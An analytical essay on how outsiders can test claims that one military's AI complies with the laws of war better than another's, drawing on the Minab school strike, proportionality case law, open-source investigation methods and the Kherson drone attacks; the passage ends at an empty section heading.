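# Checking Claims That One Military's AI Obeys the Laws of War Better Than Another's

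## The rules of war, military AI and the claims made about it

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits whom armed forces may attack, what weapons they may use and how much harm they may cause to civilians. Several militaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort drone footage, rank possible targets and, in some weapons, select the target. Governments that use AI this way generally say they do so lawfully. Occasionally an official also makes a comparative claim, a statement that one military's AI complies with IHL better than another's. The systems are secret, so anyone outside the two militaries must check such a claim without examining the systems directly.

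### What officials have claimed

The clearest comparative claim comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. In its 2021 *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission judged that Pentagon procedures could ensure lawful use of autonomous weapons, and that there was "little evidence that U.S. competitors", among which it named Russia and China, "have equivalent rigorous procedures". The claim concerns both AI and the laws of war, but it compares procedures rather than anything a system has done.

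The case for it also relies heavily on the absence of published policies. Neither Russia nor China had published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and their processes were "secret, if they exist at all". From this the commissioners concluded that the two countries "likely do not have" equivalent targeting procedures. Observers in Washington can't tell a secret procedure from a missing one, so that conclusion needs more support than it got. The commissioners did offer some positive evidence, namely that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots to Syria and that a Chinese manufacturer advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Those facts bear on how cautious the two countries are, but neither shows that an unlawful attack took place.

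Lieutenant General Richard Moore of the US Air Force made a looser comparison on 20 July 2023 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. According to Defense One's *Pentagon AI more ethical than adversaries' because of 'Judeo-Christian society'* (2023), Moore said that "our society is a Judeo-Christian society and we have a moral compass", that not everybody has one, and that what an adversary would do "depends who plays by the rules of warfare and who doesn't". Stars and Stripes (2023) reported several experts' reply that people from many religious and ethical traditions can work through the dilemmas AI poses. A more basic problem is that Moore's claim cannot be checked. He compared the values of societies without naming an AI system and, as Washington Examiner's *Air Force general says 'Judeo-Christian' roots will help the U.S. military's ethical use of AI* pointed out, did not say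 which country might ignore the ethics of military AI.

Most of the statements from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 compare conduct and do not mention AI. On 10 March, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, said that "No nation takes more precautions to ensure there's never targeting of civilians", according to the Russian state agency's report, TASS's *Pentagon chief says world does not appreciate US efforts*. Three days later, Hegseth boasted of employing "Every tool of AI" and, later in the same briefing, said that only one side in the conflict "never targets civilians", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). He did not connect the two remarks, though a listener easily might. An Israeli military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, drew the same kind of contrast during the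 previous year's fighting. ANI's *Israel conducted precise strikes on terror targets, Iran fired missiles toward civilians*, from June 2025, reports that he contrasted Israeli "precise strikes" with Iranian missiles fired "indiscriminately". His comparison was also about where missiles went and did not involve software.

Other officials talk about military AI without comparing their own side's with an adversary's. On 11 March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to reports of American AI use in Venezuela and Iran by condemning "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He accused the United States but left the audience to infer that China behaves better. The same day the US commander in the Middle East, Admiral Brad Cooper, released a video that described only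 the American side, promising that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

Beijing and Washington both publicly affirm human control, so that affirmation cannot be used to rank them. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, called the Chinese criticism hypocritical because Chinese military writers treat AI as a core enabler of future operations. They also found that the same writers insist on human supervision and warn against overreliance on automated decisions. A Russian diplomat quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* also referred to human control, acknowledging that "for many delegations the priority is human control", but the remark describes what other states want.

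### Three rules and the states they bind

IHL covers every means and method of warfare, including AI, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) confirms in its June 2026 *Frequently asked questions*. Arguments about targeting rely mainly on three IHL rules.

Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Suppose a drone crew watches two lorries leave a depot, one towing an artillery piece and the other carrying flour to a bakery. The crew may attack the lorry towing the gun but not the one carrying flour. If the gunners in the first lorry climb out and surrender, the crew may not attack them either.

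Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A lone sniper on the roof of an apartment block where forty families are sheltering is a lawful target, but a bomb that brings down the whole block to kill the sniper would almost certainly break the rule. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the words "expected" and "anticipated" tie the judgement to the moment before the attack. Watson (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that commanders decide in good faith on the information they have at the time. A death toll alone therefore does not settle whether an attack was lawful.

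The duty to take precautions requires a military to do everything feasible to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. For example, a planner who wants to destroy a store of artillery shells beside a market would check that the photographs of the site are from this week, choose a smaller bomb, and schedule the strike for three in the morning, when the stalls are empty.

Hegseth's two claims concern different rules. "Never targets civilians" covers only deliberate breaches of distinction. A force can sincerely mean it and still fail to check what a building is. The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* made this objection about the strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, which early US findings reportedly attributed to outdated targeting data. "More precautions" concerns the right rule, but there is some evidence against it.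 In a U.S. Senate letter to Hegseth (2026), the signatories complained that civilian-harm staff at the US combatant commands had been cut by more than 90 percent, and that the team at the command running the Iran war had gone from ten people to one full-time post. If those numbers are right, they weaken any boast about American precautions. They don't show how the US compares with another military, because nobody in that exchange had counted the equivalent staff elsewhere.

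Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out all three rules. Russia, China, Ukraine, Britain, France and Germany are parties to it. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Distinction, proportionality and precautions also bind states outside the treaty as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. A comparison of the American and Chinese militaries, for example, can therefore apply the same core rules to both.

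Article 36 of the Protocol obliges parties to review the legality of new weapons. It is less clear whether other states have the same duty, though *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) says that it "arguably" reflects customary law. An outsider has to check that a state is bound by a treaty duty before marking it down for a breach.

### One target, from detection to strike

Military AI used in attacks takes two main forms. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who then decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The difference does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems running on simple rule-based software can be autonomous weapons, and that a decision-support system can feed information to a weapon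 without making it autonomous, provided a person still decides whether to attack.

A crew might park a truck-mounted missile launcher in a farm shed at the edge of a village. Satellites and drones take far more pictures of the area than analysts can look at, and image-recognition software flags a shape that resembles a launcher. Another program links the shape to radio signals and to earlier launches nearby, and scores the match. If the match is wrong and nobody catches it, it becomes a problem of distinction. An analyst is responsible for catching it, and might ask when the images were taken and what else fits the shape. This check is a precaution.

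The launcher is then added to a list of targets, which software can rank by importance or by how soon they are likely to move. According to *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, US forces acknowledged using AI to compile and sort targets in Iran, in a process that reportedly led to more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours. The next step is to choose the bomb and the angle of attack. A program may estimate how many people are in the neighbouring houses and suggest a munition that would spare them. Despite its worries, the ICRC sees a real opportunity to reduce harm here, if the data are good. The estimate informs the proportionality judgement, but someone still has to decide what the launcher is worth.

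A commander, perhaps with a lawyer's advice, then approves or refuses. Cooper's promise covers this decision, but how much it protects the village depends on what the commander has time to do. Cooper also said that AI tools turn processes of hours or days into seconds, and the ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output, especially under time pressure. A commander who approves a recommendation after ten seconds has made "the final decision" just as much as one who first calls for fresh pictures. After the strike, software may compare images from before and after to advise on whether to hit the shed again.

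To make the same attack with an autonomous weapon, the commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it searches, over a patch of countryside. It carries a target profile, which is the outline, heat or radar signature of a launcher. People make all their judgements in advance, when they choose the area, time limit and profile. Nobody selects the particular launcher, and no analyst is there to notice if a milk tanker matches the profile. Warships have long used autonomous defences against incoming missiles, but a village is a much harder setting because more things there resemble the target.

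So "a military's AI" is rarely one thing, and may be half a dozen programs used at different steps, along with the people who use them and the orders they work under. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) stresses the gap between what AI-enabled systems can do and the rules on how people use them. The ICRC made a similar point in legal terms when it told the United Nations that the duty to comply with the laws of war falls on humans, not on the system.

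Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate targets, could in principle pass a formal weapons review, and that the main problem is how forces used them in Gaza, at great speed and volume. A system's use can also change over time. The American system Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later used it for targeting. So even an outsider who knew exactly how accurate each military's system was would not know which military's attacks were more lawful.

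### What "without access" means

An outsider "without access" lacks five sources of evidence. The code would show what a program can do and what limits its designers built in. The training data would show what the program learned to treat as a launcher or a fighter, and where the examples came from. Test results would give its error rates, at least under test conditions. Logs would record what it recommended on a given day, its confidence score, and how long a person looked before approving. The operators could explain what they understood, what their orders permitted and whether they felt able to say no. The logs and the operators probably matter most for judging one particular attack, because the code can't show what happened in it.

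States have strong reasons to withhold all of this information. NSCAI concluded that proving whether a weapon is autonomous would require giving foreign inspectors short-notice access to its code, and that states were unlikely to agree because of the risk to their own systems. Even a country's own legislators may lack the information. After the Minab strike, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), three members of the US Congress, wrote to Hegseth for information about their own country's operation. Common Dreams reported that they asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to immediately disclose the role of AI in their use of force, and to stop basing targeting decisions on it until safeguards exist.

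Still, a fair amount of evidence remains. People film attacks, which leave craters, weapon fragments, casualties and witnesses. Commercial satellites photograph the sites before and after. Investigators can count civilian deaths and compare the counts across wars. Soldiers and contractors leak documents or talk to reporters, officials boast at briefings, and companies advertise their products and publish contracts. Some governments release their targeting policies, their rules on autonomous weapons or an account of how they conduct legal reviews, and researchers can test commercial software that resembles military software. Governments also collect intelligence about each other from satellites and sensors, and sometimes share it. Two adversaries could also agree to show each other, or a third party, a limited part of what they otherwise hide.

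## What it means to say that one military's AI complies better

Someone who says that one military's AI complies with IHL better than another's could mean any of four things:

1. The system makes fewer recognition errors, so it less often takes a bus for a missile launcher.
2. The force can lawfully use the system in more settings, such as a village as well as the open sea.
3. The force that uses the system breaks the law less often.
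4. The force has better safeguards, such as legal advice, checks on targets and investigations of mistakes.

NSCAI's comparison of American, Russian and Chinese procedures was a claim about safeguards, while Hegseth's "never targets civilians" was about how often a force breaks the law. Neither claim proves the other. Accurate software and careful procedures probably do often lead to fewer unlawful attacks, but any of the four claims can be true while the other three are false.

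### How the four meanings come apart

Two hypothetical armies, North and South, both use AI to find targets. In each case below, North does better than South in only one respect.

Suppose that in tests North's software mistakes two in every hundred civilian lorries for military ones, while South's mistakes six. But North mounts its software on a drone with a heavy warhead that nobody can call off after launch, so North cannot lawfully use it near houses. South's drone is small, and its operator can abort an attack. North's orders also count every government vehicle as a military target, and no lawyer reviews them. North's drones therefore reliably identify and destroy the agriculture ministry's seed lorries.

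*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025) explains why accuracy can't fix this problem. People first decide which kinds of person or object are lawful targets, then choose a classification method and the features it will rely on. A person or program then classifies and locates a particular target. An accurate classifier will therefore reproduce a mistake in the legal decision. Wolf's example is Lavender, which +972 Magazine described as scoring most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposing anyone above a threshold as a member of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The facts are disputed, and Wolf does not vouch for them. But in any system built like that, an officer who lowers the threshold will put more civilians on the list without changing the software.

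An error rate also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to Maven today, but they show how much one system's accuracy can vary with the weather.

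Suppose that North can lawfully use its weapon in more places than South can. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) describes what makes a setting hard for a machine: how much of the scene its sensors cover, how many other people and vehicles are moving about, and whether things change while the program is still calculating. A city street is hard in all three ways. North can still use its missile there because the warhead is small and an operator watching the video can steer it away in the last seconds. North needs the operator because its software makes more mistakes than South's. South's missile would bring down a whole building, so South can lawfully fire it only at sea. In practice, though, North's operators have stopped watching the video and nobody investigates when they hit the wrong car, while South fires only at warships and investigates every miss.

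North could also break the law less often only because it is fighting in a desert. Its software is poor, it can lawfully use its one heavy missile only in empty country, and it employs no military lawyers, but almost no civilians are within range. South has better software, a weapon it could lawfully use in a town, and lawyers at every headquarters. But it is fighting house to house in a city of two million people, and its troops carry out unlawful attacks every month. If the armies swapped places, North's record would probably be worse than South's.

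Finally, North might have the better safeguards: lawyers, a no-strike list, and a program that warns when the intelligence on a target is old. But its commanders have orders to hit a thousand targets by morning, and they click past the warnings. Its software is also less accurate than South's, and its weapons are too heavy for towns. South has hardly any formal safeguards, but it attacks slowly and its officers are careful. A failure like North's may have preceded the Minab strike. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. Safeguards are a reason to expect fewer breaches, but someone still has to check that fewer occur.

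### Why compliance is not a score

IHL binds people, not software. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, as Wolf quotes it, places the duty of precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Whether they have breached that duty depends partly on what they knew, so the same software error can be a lawful accident in one army and a breach in another.

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) gives two invented examples. In one, autonomous drones kill several civilians because a pattern on traditional local clothing triggers a false identification when seen from one particular angle. The army had tested the drones on regional clothing but not from that angle. In the other, officers under pressure type hurried questions into a chat system that advises on targets, which lead it to favour speed over accuracy. Many of the targets they approve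 turn out to be civilians. Kwik thinks both armies appear to have met their legal duties, since nobody could reasonably have foreseen either failure.

Kwik is interested in what happens next. One army might ground the drones after the first reports while another keeps flying them. The software and its error rate are the same, but the second army's commanders now know about the clothing. Kwik presents learning from such failures as best practice rather than settled law, but a commander who ignored the reports would struggle to argue that the army had done everything feasible to verify its targets.

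Proportionality depends on foresight in a similar way. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set out the test when it tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. Under the ICTY's *Trial Chamber, Judgement and Opinion* (2003), an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who used the available information sensibly, could have expected it to cause excessive civilian casualties. The test excludes hindsight, but it doesn't excuse a commander who failed to check the available information.

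Suppose a commander bombs an ammunition store in a disused factory. Drones have watched the site for two weeks, the latest pictures are an hour old and the houses nearby are empty. Nobody in the commander's army knows that sixty civilians fleeing a neighbouring village have entered the cellar through a drainage tunnel. The attack kills all sixty, but it is probably lawful, because a reasonably well-informed person in the commander's place would have expected few or no civilian deaths.

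Another commander fires two shells into a residential district without knowing what is there. The residents all happen to be away, so the shells wreck two empty kitchens and hurt nobody, but the attack is still unlawful.

The Galić judges reasoned in much the same way about two shells that hit a football tournament in a Sarajevo car park on 1 June 1993, killing more than ten people and injuring about a hundred. The judges had no evidence that the gunners knew about the match. The attack was unlawful if the gunners had fired at random, without taking feasible steps to verify the target. It was also unlawful if they had known about the match and aimed at the soldiers in the crowd, because anyone would have expected excessive harm to the civilians, many of them children. Half the victims turned out to be soldiers, according to ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the tribunal's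 summary of the case, but this did not change the judges' conclusion.

Whether the shelling of the empty kitchens is also a crime depends on the court. Case Matrix Network, a legal database, quotes ICTY appeal judges who required death, serious injury or something equally grave to convict anyone of attacking civilians, and International Criminal Court judges who held that the crime occurs when the attack is launched. A count of convictions could therefore miss breaches that a count of unlawful attacks would include. A count of deaths would also miss the shelling of the kitchens.

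Real attacks are seldom as clear as the invented ones. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft dropped two bombs on a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia and hit a passenger train, killing at least ten people. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the ICTY prosecutor concluded that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the crew had not aimed at the train. It recommended against an investigation, though its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000), a report on NATO's violations of the laws of war, also discusses the strike. Anyone counting unlawful attacks would have to decide whether to follow the committee or Amnesty.

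The committee also had totals for the whole campaign, about 500 civilian deaths in 10,484 strike sorties. It held that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because the attacks are considered together. The judges in an earlier ICTY case, Kupreškić, had suggested that repeated attacks of doubtful legality might together be unlawful. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the harm from separate attacks should be added together, which is a good reason not to treat deaths per sortie as a measure of compliance.

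### What a claim built on incidents must show

A claim about accuracy needs test results, and a claim about safeguards needs evidence of procedures. A claim that one force breaks the law less often, and that its AI is the reason, usually rests on particular attacks. Anyone making it has six things to show:

1. The attack happened as described.
2. The named force carried it out.
3. The attack broke a rule of IHL.
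4. AI contributed to the breach.
5. Such breaches are more frequent than the other side's in comparable conditions.
6. AI explains the difference, rather than orders, intelligence or intent.

The Minab strike has been scrutinised far more than most attacks, but it still supports only part of such a claim. There is little doubt that it happened. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that more than 120 children were killed. The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is also strong. Just Security cites video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the neighbouring naval facility on the same day, and notes that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks.

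The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to a passage quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The mission also judged that US forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

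AI's contribution is much less certain. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, American media were reporting that Pentagon investigators blamed overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and old images, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some staff at the US command had apparently expected Maven to flag outdated information. If so, the problem may have been what staff assumed the AI would do, rather than the AI misreading an image.

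The strike shows very little about how often violations happen or what causes them. One attack isn't enough to calculate a rate, and the UN mission's findings against Iran don't help compare how the two militaries choose targets, because they concern Iran's crackdown on protesters. 凤凰网 also relays a report that a US analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. An army without AI could have bombed the same school by relying on that database.

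Someone comparing two militaries has to establish, for both sides' attacks, what happened, who attacked, whether the attack broke the laws of war, and what part AI played. Otherwise the side whose attacks are easier to film will tend to look worse. A short list of breaches is evidence that an army complies better only if its attacks have been investigated as thoroughly as the other army's.

A conclusion that depends on six steps can be doubtful even when each step is fairly safe. The probability that all six hold is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later step given the ones before it. If each of these probabilities is 90 percent, the probability that all six hold is about 53 percent. If each is 80 percent, it is about 26 percent. To be 90 percent confident that all six hold, one would need about 98 percent at every step.

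Even these numbers are high, because some items must hold for both sides. Counting those items once for each side gives ten steps instead of six, and the result is about 35 percent at 90 percent each and 11 percent at 80 percent each. In practice, the steps also won't all be equally likely. If five of the six are at 95 percent and the last, whether AI explains the difference, is at 50 percent, the result is about 39 percent. Better footage of the attacks would not make that last step more likely, so it could not raise the result above 50 percent.

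The 53 percent figure is the chance that every step of this argument holds, not the chance that the comparative claim is true, since one army's AI might lead to fewer breaches for reasons nobody has documented. The arithmetic also understates the reliability of a comparison based on hundreds of attacks, because a mistake about one attack need not change the conclusion. Repeating the same mistake across all of them would invalidate the comparison, for instance if an investigator assumes that every precise strike at night involved AI.

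### Whether proportionality can be compared at all

Some experts would say the comparison fails much earlier, at the question of whether a rule was broken. The committee on NATO's bombing observed that proportionality involves weighing two unlike things, civilian lives and military gain. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently, and it expected commanders from different military traditions to disagree in close cases. If so, an outsider who ranks two militaries on proportionality may only be measuring how closely each one matches the outsider's own values.

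Experimental evidence supports this worry. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), a study of how people apply the rule, tested 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the US public. Participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate (Israel Democracy Institute, *Study Reveals*). Neither the academics nor the officers came close to agreeing among themselves. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. This doesn't show which military is more lawful, because the study measured questionnaire answers, not conduct in war. But it suggests that two officers could receive the same estimate of civilian deaths, apply the same rule in good faith, and reach opposite decisions.

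*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* reports a separate experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their judgements varied with the relevant facts but also with their ideology.

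The objection seems right about close cases, which make up most of the attacks that lawyers argue over, but it goes too far as a claim about every case. The NATO committee itself thought that reasonable commanders would often agree that harm was clearly disproportionate. Its examples were easy ones. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because the people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. The academics and officers in *Unreliable Protection* also responded to the relevant facts, and did so better than the laypeople. They seem to agree on what makes an attack worse, but not on the number at which it becomes unlawful. An outsider could compare how often two forces carry out attacks that almost anyone would consider disproportionate, without ranking the forces on the closer cases.

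Another way to avoid the problem is to compare something that needs no weighing. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, recommends looking at the process before an attack and the investigation after it. A still narrower measure is how often a force mistakes a protected site, such as a school or a clinic, for a military one. Outsiders can often see more of this, and whether a building was a school is a question of fact. In Minab, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite imagery also showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that there was a fair amount of public information about the school.

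Outsiders could check a claim like this: "In towns, North hit fewer schools and clinics per thousand strikes than South did, counting only buildings that were recognisable in public images beforehand and that nobody was using for military purposes." The last condition matters because a school can lose its protection if fighters turn it into a command post. Someone would still have to count the strikes and make sure the towns were comparable. Even if the claim held up, it would be evidence about how well each army verifies its targets. North could still be more willing to drop a heavy bomb on a crowded apartment block to kill one sniper.

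## Documenting attacks from outside

Outsiders can often establish what happened in an attack, who carried it out and whether it was unlawful, even without the attacker's help. Much of this work is open-source investigation, which uses publicly available material such as videos and satellite images. Investigators can learn much less this way about the software behind an attack than about the attack itself.

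### Turning a video into evidence

The standard guide is the *Berkeley Protocol*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. It divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis.

Investigators preserve a video before they know whether it is genuine, because platforms or users may delete it. They save the file, the page it came from and the time of download, and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the file. A matching hash years later shows that nobody has edited the saved copy. It doesn't show that the original video was genuine. But OHCHR warns that without careful collection and preservation, the material is not reliable enough to establish facts in a case.

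To find where someone filmed a video, investigators compare features such as a minaret, a roofline or a bend in the road with satellite images and older photographs. Many clips show too little for this. *The use of explosive weapons in videos and images* describes how Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, scored clips from Gaza on a scale from one (generic or blurry) to five (unique or noticeable features).

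Shadows can help establish the time of day. If a ten-metre lamp post casts a ten-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. At a known place on a known date, that happens at most twice, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. If the date is unknown, it can be no later than the date of the first upload. Satellite images may narrow the range further, for instance if they show a roof intact on Monday and with a hole in it on Wednesday.

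Satellites miss a lot of damage, though. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* (2026), a review by an Iranian-American advocacy group, reports 7,645 damaged buildings from satellite images and 125,630 damaged units from registration on the ground. Part of the gap arises because a block of forty flats counts as one building but forty units. But satellites also can't see blown-out windows or a collapsed stairwell, so an intact roof doesn't prove that nobody died in the building.

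Identifying the weapon means matching fragments, footage and damage to known munitions. In a disputed case from the Iran war, explosions on 28 February 2026 hit a sports hall, a school and two residential areas in Lamerd, southern Iran, killing at least 21 people. Experts told BBC Verify that a projectile in the footage was probably a Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), a new US weapon (Thomas, Jalali and Sardarizadeh, 2026). The New York Times and its own experts reached the same view from the missile's silhouette, the explosion just above the target and damage consistent with the small tungsten pellets that a PrSM blasts outward.

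US Central Command denied it. Its spokesman said, in a statement reproduced by Iran Chamber, that US forces had launched no strikes within 30 miles of Lamerd that day. He added that the munition looked twice as long as a 13-foot PrSM and resembled an Iranian Hoveyzeh cruise missile. Analysts quoted by Common Dreams replied that the Hoveyzeh's distinctive features do not appear in the video, and that no public information suggests Iranian cruise missiles explode in the air or carry tungsten pellets. The analysts' case seems stronger, because estimating a missile's length from a video requires knowing its distance, whereas an airburst and pellet damage are much harder to mistake for something else.

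Witnesses can supply details that footage doesn't show, such as whether fighters had been using a building. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), on Gaza, explains that researchers match the names in local reports to the health ministry's official lists where they can, which makes it harder to count one person twice. Airwars also assumes that a victim was a civilian unless a source says otherwise, a sensible rule for finding harm but one that would be poor for proving that an attack was unlawful.

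### How sure is sure enough

Suppose an explosion kills people outside a bakery. One neighbour posts about it, and Airwars grades the incident "weak". Then a local newspaper and a hospital worker report the deaths and name the air force responsible, which raises the grade to "fair". If another witness blames a misfired rocket from the other side, the grade becomes "contested". If the dead all turn out to have been fighters, Airwars may mark the incident "discounted". If the air force accepts responsibility for killing civilians, the grade is "confirmed".

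The record gives the civilian death toll as a range. If one source reports four civilian deaths and another reports seven, the record includes both numbers. If sources disagree about whether the dead were civilians, the minimum is zero.

These grades are useful but awkward for comparing armies. An incident is "confirmed" only if the military admits it, so a military that investigates and admits its mistakes will have more confirmed incidents than one that denies everything. The standard for "fair" can also vary slightly between wars. Airwars generally looks for two or more credible sources and likely or confirmed action by the force nearby. In Gaza, where local sources often assume the attacker was Israel, one source that names the attacker is enough if the incident is otherwise credible.

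A UN inquiry instead asks whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a violation took place. Inquiries usually consider this standard met when reliable, consistent information would persuade an ordinarily prudent person. At the International Criminal Court, judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. So a UN finding requires roughly as much support as an ICC arrest warrant.

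A trial also has to prove that a particular person is guilty, and the defense can challenge the evidence, while a UN inquiry may hear only one side. Farge (2026), in *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*, reports a UN inquiry's finding about Israel's June 2025 strike on Tehran's Evin prison. The UN mission on Iran relied on interviews, satellite imagery and other documents. Israel's seat was empty when the mission's chair presented the report to the Human Rights Council.

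Investigators can compare two armies using a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires, provided they apply it to both armies and can get evidence about both. If they counted only attacks that led to convictions, they would have almost nothing to compare.

### The drones over Kherson

Kherson is a Ukrainian city on the right bank of the Dnipro. Russian forces captured it in 2022 and withdrew across the river that November. From July 2024, small drones from the Russian-held bank attacked people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus.

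*They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, is the fullest public investigation of these attacks. The commission interviewed 91 people, examined more than 300 publicly available videos and geolocated 124 of them. It also read more than 600 Telegram posts and collected death certificates and medical reports.

The best evidence combined testimony with drone video. A 33-year-old man told the commission that a drone had followed him down a street in January 2025. He hid under a tree, and the drone stopped above him. He jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive, which badly injured his leg. A Russian Telegram channel published the drone's video of the attack.

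Attribution was easier than usual because a river separated the two armies. Residents saw or heard the drones arrive from the Russian side. The make of the drones did little to identify the attacker, since most of those visible were commercial models made by the Chinese company DJI, which both armies use. But the videos could only have come from the drones' original feed, and the channels that posted them credited units of Russia's 18th Combined Arms Army and its "Dnepr" Group of Forces. The commission confirmed that both were operating in the province and identified some of their commanders.

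It concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians and the crime against humanity of murder, and that the attacks were meant primarily to spread terror. Publishing the videos was also a war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. Ukrainian prosecutors reported 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. Human Rights Watch investigated the attacks separately and also found deaths, injuries and widespread fear that had driven residents away.

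In May 2025 the commission said that the attacks might amount to forcible transfer, the crime of driving people from their homes. By October it had found the same tactics along more than 300 kilometres of the river, up from 100, and concluded that forcible transfer had taken place. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) drew on 226 further interviews, some about deportations, and more than 500 videos, 247 of which were geolocated. The commission had also identified individual drone operators.

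Russia did not recognise the commission and answered none of its questions about the drones. By October 2025 it had left 35 written requests for access, information and meetings unanswered. Russian authorities alleged that Ukrainian drones were attacking civilians in occupied areas. The commission could not visit those areas, but it interviewed people who had left them. None had directly seen a drone attack on a civilian target, so the commission drew no conclusion. A year later, lack of access to Russia also kept it from examining Ukrainian strikes in detail for its report on attacks on energy infrastructure, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

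The Kherson findings are therefore strong evidence about Russian conduct, but they can't show how Russian and Ukrainian drone pilots compare. The commission neither confirmed nor ruled out the allegations against Ukraine. Russia prevented an investigation of those allegations, although it had the most to gain from one.

### What the pilot saw

In Kherson, investigators could watch the same footage the drone pilot had watched, whereas after an ordinary air strike they have to work out what the attackers knew from a crater. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and the commission saw no soldiers or military equipment near the victims in the incidents it investigated. Operators chased people with drones, sometimes over long distances, and in some cases waited for a car to stop and the passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive. One Telegram post addressed to civilians in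 the area read "any movement is a target".

A pilot who follows a visibly civilian cyclist and then drops a grenade can hardly claim it was a mistake, so such an attack is very strong evidence of intent.

The Kherson attacks are evidence about Russian pilots and reveal little about whether Russia's military AI obeys the law. According to the commission, a remote pilot looked through the drone's camera, selected the target and released the explosive. If a program had flagged a car beforehand or helped steer a drone in its last few seconds, the video might not show it. Even if software had put a box around the cyclist, the pilot could still see who it was.

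The videos are also only those that the units or their supporters chose to publish. That hardly weakens the case that these attacks were deliberate, but it means the collection can't be used to estimate what share of all Russian drone attacks hit civilians.

### When two allies bomb the same country

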